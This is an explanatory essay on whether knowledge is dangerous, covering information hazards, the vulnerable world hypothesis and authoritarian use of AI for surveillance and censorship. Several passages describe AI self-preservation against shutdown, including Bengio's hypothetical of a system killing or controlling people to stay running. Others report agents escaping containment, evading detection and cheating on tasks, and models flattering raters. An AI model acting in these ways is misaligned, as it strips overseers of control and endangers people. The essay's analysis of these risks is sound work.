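# Whether knowledge itself can be dangerous: misuse by dictators and loss of control to a self-preserving AI

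## The question and the terms it needs

People have long asked whether knowledge itself can be dangerous. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the question more pressing because some AI systems hold more knowledge than any one person, and developers now build systems that act on it. In May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described two dangers in *AI Scientists*. Once an AI system can plan and act on given goals, those goals "could be malicious in the wrong hands", or they could include self-preservation, either in its own right or as a by-product of another goal.

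Two AI systems might hold exactly the same knowledge and be dangerous for different reasons. One serves a person with malicious goals, such as a dictator who orders it to find and track his opponents. The other is Bengio's example of self-preservation, in which no person has malicious goals. An AI system whose main objective is to keep itself running may calculate that some people would like to turn it off, and may prevent this by killing them or finding a way to control them.

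### From knowledge to harm

Several steps lie between knowledge and harm. Suppose a family pins up a note in the village shop telling the neighbours that the house will be empty until Sunday. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses a similar case, a burglar who knows when the owners will return, to show how information can strengthen an enemy. For the note to lead to a theft, someone must read it, be able to force a lock, want what is in the house, and have a crowbar, a van and a free evening.

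The chain therefore runs from knowledge to ability, then to an agent with a goal, then to means to act, and then to harm. A person can have knowledge without the ability to use it. The genome of the Ebola virus is public, as Bostrom notes, but downloading it does not by itself enable a person to make the virus.

Bengio asks what would happen if an artificial agent had the intelligence to do major harm but lacked the barriers that hold people back. Machines have none of these barriers by default. Some barriers, such as empathy and the habit of adopting other people's norms, affect what a person wants. Others, such as laws and limits on how much power one individual can gather, affect what a person can get away with.

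A strong link can also make up for a weak one. Bostrom argues that the threat from a sufficiently advanced AI may depend much more on its intelligence and goals than on the physical powers it starts with. A system that can only exchange text with its keepers might persuade one of them to act for it, or break into other computers and use them to run machinery. If that is right, denying an agent tools protects people less as the agent becomes more capable.

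### What "knowledge itself is dangerous" can mean

The claim has at least three readings, and they give different answers about the note in the shop.

On the strictest reading, "knowledge itself can be dangerous" means that the knowledge does harm regardless of what anyone wants. Bostrom recalls that when work made his father miss an important football match, his father would avoid the news until he could watch the repeat, but his grandfather could never resist dropping hints about the result. The hints spoiled the suspense, though nobody meant any harm. A graver case is a dying mother who learns that her only son has been killed in a war. The note about the empty house is not dangerous in this strict sense, because if a neighbour reads it and comes round to water the plants, neither the neighbour nor the family is worse off.

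The claim can also mean that spreading the knowledge raises expected harm, given the people and institutions that exist. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the chance of a burglary during the holiday is 1 in 1,000, the note raises it to 1 in 100, and a burglary would cost the family €10,000. The expected loss rises from €10 to €100, so the note is dangerous from the moment it goes up, even if no thief ever walks into the shop. In a village where nobody steals, the same note would add almost nothing to the expected loss. This calculation doesn't settle whether to put the note up, because a neighbour who reads it may also spot a burst pipe, and that benefit has to be counted too.

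Or the claim may be true only in the weak sense that knowledge is harmless until an agent with a bad goal has it. The neighbour can safely know that the house is empty. The danger begins when the burglar finds out, so it is the burglar who must be dealt with.

Someone who counts expected harm and someone who blames the burglar disagree about when the danger begins, and so about whether to take the note down or catch thieves, even if they agree on every fact about the village. Much depends on whether anyone can tell in advance who will read the note. The shopkeeper probably can, but nobody can tell who will read a file that strangers copy from one computer to another, so waiting for a bad holder to appear may leave too little time to act.

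Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers both the spoiled match and the burglar's tip. It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information and commands. A dictator who proclaims an invasion does great damage, but the damage comes from giving the order, not from any truth it conveys.

### Agents, misuse, alignment and loss of control

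An agent is a person or system that chooses actions to reach goals. Saying that software has a goal does not imply that it has an inner life. In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio compares this to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. Training by trial and error rewarded certain results, and the system now behaves as if it were pursuing them. Describing those results as the system's goals is useful because it helps predict what the system will do next.

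Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with a technology. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, calls this "malicious use" and includes fraud, blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It lists loss of control separately, under malfunctions, alongside ordinary failures such as invented facts and faulty code. This separation is sensible because a malfunctioning system, unlike a misused one, does not do what its user wants.

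Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and those of the people it is meant to serve, and misalignment is a mismatch between them. Some writers use the word more broadly. In 2023, Bengio applied it to governments and companies as well as machines, and measured them all against norms that stand in for humanity's well-being. This broad sense makes alignment good by definition, but in the narrow sense, an AI system that hunts down a dictator's opponents for him is aligned, because its goals match his. So anyone who calls a system aligned also has to name its alignment target, the person or group whose goals its makers built it to follow.

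Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that there must be "no clear path to regaining control", so a lapse that the operators notice and end within the hour does not count.

Self-preservation is behaviour by which an AI keeps people from shutting it down, replacing it or altering it, whatever the cause. A user may have told the system to keep running at all costs, or the system may be reproducing a theme common throughout human writing. Staying in operation may also be an instrumental goal for the system, one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

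Self-preservation need not lead to loss of control, since a system may resist shutdown so clumsily that its operators can still shut it down. People might also lose control of a system that does not try to preserve itself, for instance because they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Misuse and self-preservation can also occur together. Bengio remarks that some people would like superhuman AI to replace humanity. One of them might deliberately build a self-preserving system.

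### How a language model holds knowledge and becomes an agent

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network made of layers of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units are called weights. In the first stage of training, known as pretraining, the network learns to imitate a vast body of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The resulting knowledge is a pattern spread across the weights. Nobody types in facts, and no particular place in the network holds a sentence about locks or viruses. When someone asks how a lock works, the model uses this pattern to produce an explanation, which has no further effect unless that person acts on it.

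A second stage, reinforcement learning, makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. Bengio describes developers rewarding the model for writing out private reasoning that leads to correct answers, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. After that, turning the model into an agent takes little more than a task and a connection to some tools. The model receives the task as text and produces a command, such as an instruction to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, from which the model produces its next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished. This setup gives the model a goal and the means to act without changing the knowledge it already had.

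A model may get goals from sources other than its task. Bengio points out that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing their own goals, and that a model that imitates their writing reproduces those patterns too. Rewarding the model for pleasing human raters adds another, rather vague aim, which it can satisfy by flattery as well as by honesty. This complicates the comparison with the burglar, who wanted the family's silver before he saw the note. The same training can give a model both knowledge and goals, so a developer may find it hard to supply one without some of the other.

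Companies have a strong reason to build agents anyway. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a conference talk, Bengio says agents' abilities have grown rapidly partly because automating human work is commercially valuable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work both alone and in large teams. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because "often" is a lower bar than "reliably", but agents are clearly completing longer tasks.

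Agents have also used these abilities in ways nobody authorised. A swarm of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed the breach. Bengio describes incidents from those months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

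According to the February review, the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but the review relied on evidence published before December 2025, more than half a year before the breach. AI systems now have more ability and means to act than they did when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The breach alone does not show that the agents were protecting themselves, because cheating on a task is a different aim from staying switched on.

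### Four positions

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. Franzen sees a much higher risk that some humans will send AI on destructive missions against others.

Bengio worries most about AI that acts on its own goals. In a September 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, which RTL Today carried, he called autonomous action the central threat. He still worries about misuse by dictators, the danger he put first in his 2023 sentence. His proposed remedy, which he now calls Scientist AI, is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. He was still warning about AI in late November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

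Bostrom holds that some knowledge is hazardous, and his paper sorts these hazards into types. He does not estimate how common or serious the harms are compared with the benefits of information, and he grants that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further in that direction and regards ignorance as the greater hazard. "All evils are due to a lack of knowledge", he told the science writer John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. Yet when Horgan asked what worried him most, Deutsch named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, a fear much closer to Franzen's than to Bengio's. He added that there was no plan to defend anyone against such people, which, on his account of evil, is itself a lack of knowledge.

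## How true information can cause harm

Under Bostrom's definition, an information hazard need only carry a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, explains in a guide to the term that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The organisation also advises against calling all of biology an information hazard, because people should have a specific reason to expect harm before they use the term.

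### Two ways of sorting the hazards

Bostrom sorts hazards by how the information travels and, separately, by the harm it does. Information can travel as specific data, as a general idea, or as a hint about which known facts deserve attention. Other ways are easier to overlook. People copy templates, such as bad role models, often without noticing. They also judge others by the subjects they discuss, so an able scholar may avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks. A vivid description can stir up feelings that a dry account of the same event would not.

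The genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus is a data hazard. That virus may have killed more than 50 million people, and its sequence is public. In 2011, Bostrom worried about the combination of such sequences with machines for making DNA. The risk from the sequence grew as these machines became better and easier to obtain.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without detailed instructions. Once a well-trained physicist realizes that splitting atoms could power a bomb, she may be able to work out the rest herself. News that somebody else has built one also helps her, because she then knows it can be done.

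An attention hazard can arise without any new information. An attacker has many ways to do harm and doesn't know which would work best. If a government's experts talk constantly about defending against one kind of attack, they shorten his search, even if every fact they mention is already public. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

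Bostrom's other list sorts hazards by their effects. The examples below are his.

| Where the harm falls | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and enemies | Knowledge strengthens an opponent, or makes its holder a target | Two doctors refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife, and a court later condemned them to death |
| Society and markets | News upsets a norm or market that rests on shared expectations | Buyers who know that sellers can spot a bad used car offer too little for the good ones |
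| Reasoning | True information misleads or tempts people | People who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries Africa has |
| Valued experiences | Knowing spoils something that depends on not knowing | Hide-and-seek is no fun if there is nowhere to hide |
| Information systems | Inputs disrupt a system, or a working system serves a bad purpose | A modern Stalin could search emails that his enemies wrote before he took power |
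| Development | Progress gives people powers that they can abuse | Early quantum physics laid the foundations for the atomic bomb |

The note in the village shop belongs on both lists because it is data and it strengthens an enemy. But several rows of the table involve no enemy, and the strictest reading of "knowledge itself is dangerous" has to be tested against those rows.

### Harm without ill will

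On that reading, knowledge does harm regardless of what anyone wants. The spoiled football match and the dying mother fit it, but in both cases the harm is in how somebody feels. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that true news can also leave sensible people materially worse off, even when nobody wishes them ill and nobody makes a mistake.

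Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, each expect to harvest 49 sacks of corn. Hail will strike one of their farms, with equal chances, and leave only one sack there. In spring they plan to sign a contract under which the farmer who escapes the hail gives the other 24 sacks. Each would then be sure of 25.

Both farmers are risk-averse, meaning an extra sack matters more to them when they have few than when they have many. A simple way to represent this is to value sacks at the square root of their number. With the contract, each farmer gets 25 sacks, which are worth √25 = 5. Without it, each has an even chance of 49 sacks or 1, which is worth ½ × √49 + ½ × √1 = 4 on average. A guaranteed 16 sacks would be worth the same, since √16 is also 4.

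If a perfect forecaster announces, before they sign, that the hail will hit Ben's farm, Ana no longer has any reason to sign, and the farmers lose the chance to share the risk. Ana keeps 49 sacks instead of the 25 she would have had under the contract, and Ben is left with one. But before the announcement neither farmer knew whose farm would be hit, and judged from that point, a public forecast lowers the prospects of both from 5 to 4. That is as bad as taking nine sacks from each of them, although the two farms produce 50 sacks either way.

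Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Ana and Ben would each give up as many as nine sacks to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that a whole community would pay an informed outsider to say nothing if its members were risk-averse and had not yet traded. The forecast can do this damage even if Ana wishes Ben no harm, as long as she is unwilling to give away half her corn, which a more generous neighbour would have shared anyway.

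The effect also depends on timing. The forecast does the farmers no harm if they sign the contract before hearing it, and Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news breaks. The effect depends, too, on whether anyone can act on the news. Suppose the warning lets Ben bring in part of his crop early. If he saves eight extra sacks, he ends up with nine, and the farmers' prospects are ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5, the same as under the contract. If he can save more than eight, the forecast leaves the farmers better off even though it prevents the contract. *The Two Faces of Information*, by Gaballo and Ordoñez, combines both effects in one model of an economy. Public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another, and under some conditions society is better off without it, even when it is free and precise.

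Secret news also does harm by letting the person who has it gain at others' expense. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone will have 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad, and people can trade claims to corn in either kind of year. Someone who alone learns that the year will be good sells his claims to bad-year corn, which he knows are worthless, and uses the proceeds to buy claims to good-year corn. He ends up with about 333 units. Nobody has grown any more corn, so his extra units come from other people. If everyone had heard the news, prices would have adjusted and each person would have kept 200 units.

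Bostrom adds a case in which people go wrong by watching one another. Hundreds of music fans are driving to the Glastonbury festival when they reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the way, with a two-in-three chance of being correct. The first two cars turn right. The third driver remembers a left turn, but she trusts the two drivers ahead over her own memory and follows them, as does everybody behind her. The first two drivers are both wrong one time in nine (⅓ × ⅓). When that happens, every fan gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog had hidden the car in front, each driver would have relied on their own memory. About two thirds of the fans would have arrived, and the rest could have followed the sound of the music.

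So the strictest reading is true of some knowledge, but in each of these cases the news does harm only in combination with some arrangement, such as an unsigned contract or a junction without signs. Bostrom's discussion of health insurance illustrates the same point. If customers could learn from genetic tests how ill they were likely to become, but the law kept the results from insurers, the people at high risk would buy more cover, premiums would rise, and healthier customers would leave. In an extreme case the market would collapse, though Bostrom considers this unrealistic because so much illness has causes other than genes. Publicly funded health care for all would remove the problem, he notes, and the same test results would then do far less damage.

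### Why the number of holders matters

Most fears about powerful knowledge involve malicious use. In these cases, the number of people who have the knowledge can matter more than the character of any one of them.

Suppose that n people have some destructive power and that each of them will misuse it with probability p. The chance that a given person refrains is 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore:

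1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with the power to cause harm has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of 100 such people does so is about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. With a million people, the chance rises to about 63%, even though each person is no more likely to cause harm.

No one has measured p, and the guesses differ widely. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and that no threat of punishment would stop them. Deutsch guessed that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He said this in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker (Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*). The table puts both figures into the formula.

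| People with the power | One in a million would misuse it | One in 100 million would misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 8 billion | Practically certain (about 8,000 people) | Practically certain (about 80 people) |

Deutsch's guess matters a lot if a million people have the power to destroy a city, but very little if everyone does. Eighty people who could each destroy a city would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

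n is the number of people who have the ability, which is usually much smaller than the number who can look up the data. An AI system that could coach any user through the missing steps would raise n without revealing any new facts.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is only roughly true, since one attack can give others the idea. The assumption could be entirely false for copies of a single AI model. If a million identical copies always made the same choice, the chance of any misuse would stay at one in a million, but if it happened, all million copies would misuse the power at once.

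### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses the same reasoning, in words instead of symbols. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

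His main illustration is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and by 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons. In the alternative history, anyone could have made a bomb at home from ordinary materials. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. Before long, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

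Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a grave crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

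A technology could devastate civilisation even if nobody intended mass murder. A weapon might give the state that struck first such an advantage that ordinary leaders would feel driven to use it. A profitable activity might do a little damage each time but ruin the world once billions of people took it up. Or a technology might have a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists tested a bomb that they expected to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would contribute nothing. Earlier bomb designers had calculated, fortunately correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

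Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls a rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis," under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He sees a range of positions between the two.

Nielsen also argues that ruin could be easy to cause even though it has never happened by accident. Chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, he says, whereas someone who understands a subject knows where to look. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is unknown and the idea seems absurd until the inhabitants have learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, one of them could easily start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. The example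 doesn't show that Earth has a secret of this kind, but it does show that a long safe past is weak evidence of future safety if ignorance was what kept people safe.

Bostrom's proposed remedy, much stronger global governance and policing that can stop an attack before it starts, has caused more argument than the hypothesis. He doubts that censorship would hold for long as an alternative, because other researchers would rediscover the secret. He doesn't expect much from improving people's characters either. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction, he suggests, might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, since a sufficiently destructive weapon needs very few willing users.

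He imagines this policing as a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would scan the recordings, and officers would look into anything suspicious. If a tag cost about $140 a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. He raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and there might be only days of warning before a black ball.

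Bostrom acknowledges that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not say whether the gains would outweigh this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes for the sake of argument that black balls exist but still rejects worldwide surveillance as the answer. The economist Robin Hanson, who responded to Bostrom's ideas before the final paper appeared, doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

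The formula for many holders also applies to the people who run the surveillance. They would be few, but p might be far higher for them than one in a million, since people who seek power over others are not a random sample of humanity. Surveillance would therefore reduce the risk from unknown individuals but increase the risk from rulers.

### Are facts neutral?

Many people would argue that tools and facts are neutral, and that the danger lies with the people who use them, who can be good or bad. A locksmith and a burglar know the same things about locks, and the study of viruses leads to vaccines as well as weapons. An essayist for the website Human Progress comes close to this view, writing that new knowledge can accomplish amazing things "for good or for ill". The essayist concedes that there will always be some chance that a discovery leads to mass destruction, but argues that a society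 that stops learning is more certain to die.

In the world as it is, some facts are much more useful for harm than for good. Bostrom gives the example of an easier way to make the fuel for nuclear bombs. It might also make nuclear electricity slightly cheaper, but he finds it hard to see how that could compensate for the added danger. The neutrality thesis is still right about a fact considered on its own, since nothing in the sequence of a virus favours a poisoner over a doctor.

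The thesis also concerns blame rather than prevention. If one person in a million will misuse a power and nobody can tell which one, blaming that person is fair but protects no one. And in the story of Ana and Ben, nobody is to blame.

Deutsch goes further, objecting that all evils come from insufficient knowledge, so the cure is more knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (quoted on the web page *The Principle of Optimism*), he writes that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time". Elsewhere in the book, he points out that even a winter night in Oxfordshire can kill a person without clothes or shelter, both of which people had to learn how to make.

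In a 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch argued that every white ball people draw from the urn reduces the number of black balls left inside. For most of human history a large asteroid would have wiped out humanity, but now, he said, it would "just mean higher taxation". Knowledge of vaccines plausibly gives similar protection against some diseases. Deutsch did not present his argument as a law of nature, and he accepted that the next ball could be black.

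The 1954 bomb test supports his principle, because the scientists were wrong about their own device and better knowledge would have prevented the surprise. But even if every evil comes from some missing knowledge, it doesn't follow that each new piece of knowledge reduces evil. Suppose everyone in a village learns to pick locks before anyone learns to make better ones. Burglaries will probably rise. The villagers can truthfully blame their ignorance of better locks, but they would have been safer that year without the lesson in lock-picking.

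The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a related objection from the economist Tyler Cowen. Destroying things costs much less than building them, so what happens when a new kind of bomb costs $60,000? Deutsch answered that people have become steadily safer throughout the history of civilisation and that nobody yet has the technology to end it. Unleashing every existing weapon would cause "a vast amount of suffering", he said, but the survivors would resolve never to do it again. His reply addresses extinction, but Bostrom set his threshold at the death of 15% of humanity, which would leave billions of survivors.

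### When defences arrive late

The main difficulty for Deutsch's view lies in his own phrase "in time", because people may find defensive knowledge only after the offensive knowledge. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as a period that begins when someone discovers an easy way to do damage and ends when people can afford to stop it. There may never be an adequate defence against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones.

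The formula shows that a late defence is a tolerable problem while few people have the power but a very serious one once many do. Let p now be the chance that a holder misuses the power in any one year, still one in a million. With a million holders, the chance of at least one misuse is 63% if the defence takes a year to arrive and 95% if it takes three. With 100 holders and a three-year delay, it is only 0.03%.

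Deutsch replies that stopping research is dangerous too. A halt leaves people exposed to every threat they have not yet learned to handle, including natural ones. He told Pinker, in a conversation hosted by Walker, that bad actors will ignore a moratorium if they can gain a military advantage. A halt may therefore leave the most dangerous people ahead.

Bostrom is closer to Deutsch on this point than the image of the urn suggests. He thinks that ending technological development would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first or soon after. He admits that this is difficult to do well.

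Deutsch also cares about the order of discoveries. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Deutsch would not stop a project merely because it might produce new knowledge, but he thought it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure first. He called this a scheduling problem of the kind that is part of any research. When Patel pressed him, he accepted that a pause until laboratories met some standard could in principle be reasonable, though he doubted that anyone would choose the right standard. In the later conversation, Pinker favored deciding such cases one by one.

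Bostrom and Deutsch therefore disagree less about whether order matters than about whether anyone can judge it. Bostrom thinks that researchers and governments can sometimes tell in advance that a line of work is too risky. Deutsch is suspicious of anyone who claims to know this, because nobody can foresee what knowledge a problem will require. He pointed out to Pinker that in 1900 no one would have looked for a new source of electricity in the properties of uranium. This is a good argument against broad bans, but it is much weaker when researchers are trying to produce the dangerous result itself.

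### Which reading survives

The strictest version of the claim, that knowledge does harm whatever anyone wants, is true only in particular cases. Hirshleifer's effect and the dying mother's grief are both real. But a contract signed a week earlier would have made the hail forecast harmless, so the forecast alone did not cause the harm.

According to the weak reading, knowledge is harmless until a bad agent has it. This view works when only a few agents have the knowledge and somebody can check who they are. It fails as their number grows, because eventually one of them is almost certainly bad, and people who wait for him to reveal himself will act too late. The view also doesn't cover accidents or the case of Ana and Ben.

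The claim that knowledge can be dangerous holds up only when it is about expected harm. Spreading a piece of knowledge can make harm more likely or more severe, given the people, institutions and defences that exist at the time. This explains how the unchanged genetic sequence of an old virus can become more dangerous. It is also compatible with Deutsch's view, since better defences lower expected harm and ignorance can raise it. Its weakness is that it relies on estimated probabilities, and Bostrom's and Deutsch's guesses at the most important one, the share of people who would misuse a terrible power, differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

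## How rulers can use AI to take and keep power

A dictator can personally arrest very few people. To stay in power, he needs information about anyone who might remove him, people to carry out his orders, and revenue to pay them. He depends on others for all three, and informers can lie, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and workers can strike. How dangerous AI is when a ruler controls it depends largely on how much of this dependence it removes.

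### Information about opponents

In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full-time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. At that rate, a country of 1.4 billion would need almost 8 million. Besides collecting letters and tapes, the staff had to read or listen to them before the police could use them.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) pointed out that sifting such material used to take millions of analysts, and warned that language models could take over the work. From a few examples, a model can learn to recognise one kind of text, such as criticism of the government, and then search for it in everything people write. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes that governments practised surveillance long before AI, but that AI has sharply cut the money and labour it takes.

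When rulers use AI to monitor people, it mostly supplies labour. The damaging knowledge, such as who met whom on a particular day, comes from cameras, phones and informers. The model's general knowledge still helps. For example, it can't detect mockery of the president without information about who he is.

A ruler who uses AI to read everyone's messages still has to separate real opponents from false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising protests, and a program flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. The ruler then has a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. Unless the ruler is willing to arrest them all, someone has to check the list. A simple classifier can't do that, but an AI agent that investigated each case might, so agents could save a ruler much more labour than classifiers do.

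Rulers suppress information selectively. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) draws on research into Chinese censorship to explain why. Criticism threatens a regime less than people's knowledge that others share their anger. A woman who privately detests the government will probably stay at home if she expects to protest alone. She may go if she learns that her neighbours are just as angry and that they know she is too. By the test of expected harm, a ruler is right to think such knowledge dangerous to him.

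### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether surveillance AI helps a government control protest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. The episodes included protests, demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The economists matched them by place and date with 7,837 government contracts awarded to China's facial-recognition companies. One contract, signed by a city police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

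They first checked whether unrest led the authorities to buy more of the technology. They compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests officials were reacting to it.

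It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Cities with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether crowds gather but is outside the police's control. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have from local conditions, such as thunder and rain, and from whether unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the predicted unrest was less likely to occur where the police already had more AI.

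Increasing the stock of police AI by one standard deviation cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. When agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

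The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that software has already replaced part of a ruler's workforce.

The amount of AI in each prefecture isn't random, even if the weather is, so something the economists didn't measure could explain both the purchases and the calm. The main estimate is also somewhat imprecise. In two of its four versions, the probability of getting a result that large by chance if AI had no effect is between 5% and 10%. News reports miss what censors hide, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, before the police had chatbots as a second kind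 of tool.

### Language models in the censor's office

OpenAI bans users who break its rules and publishes accounts of some cases. In the spring of 2025 it disrupted ten operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). One operation produced short social media comments, and some of the Chinese ones included surveillance. That October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described people with apparent links to Chinese government bodies who had used ChatGPT to plan surveillance, profile individuals and research critics.

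In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a more detailed case, in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT almost as a diary of a campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad. Operators in the campaign sometimes posed as American immigration officials. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, according to The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents*. In June 2026, OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* reported on another group of accounts, probably from China, whose users wanted political cartoons, help editing work reports, and advice on designing systems to monitor social media.

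Much of this is office work. The campaign against dissidents still needed hundreds of obedient people, and the chatbot made them somewhat more productive. The cases come from OpenAI, which can see only its own users and argues in the same publications for "democratic AI". They probably over-represent careless officials, since a cautious security service would run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign company could watch. The cases therefore show that officials use language models in this way, but they are little help in estimating how often.

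*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how China's domestic censorship system works. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, so he is not neutral, but he covers the system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. A user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

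China had more than a billion internet users by 2023, and they post far more than human censors can read. Software now scans their text, pictures and video, and people decide the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents show that in the surveillance systems China exports, software likewise flags suspicious users and analysts decide what to do about them. Law says it is unclear whether AI has made the whole apparatus much cheaper. A Taiwanese research institute estimated that China spent about 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion.

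A ruler's control of the press can also affect chatbots that he doesn't own. Fortune (2026) reports an audit of four American models with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when researchers asked in the country's main language than when they asked in English. The likely reason is the training text. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that China blocks Wikipedia and that the government-backed alternative has over 27 million entries, compared with about 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. A model trained on Chinese text from the internet will therefore learn from a lot of government-approved material.

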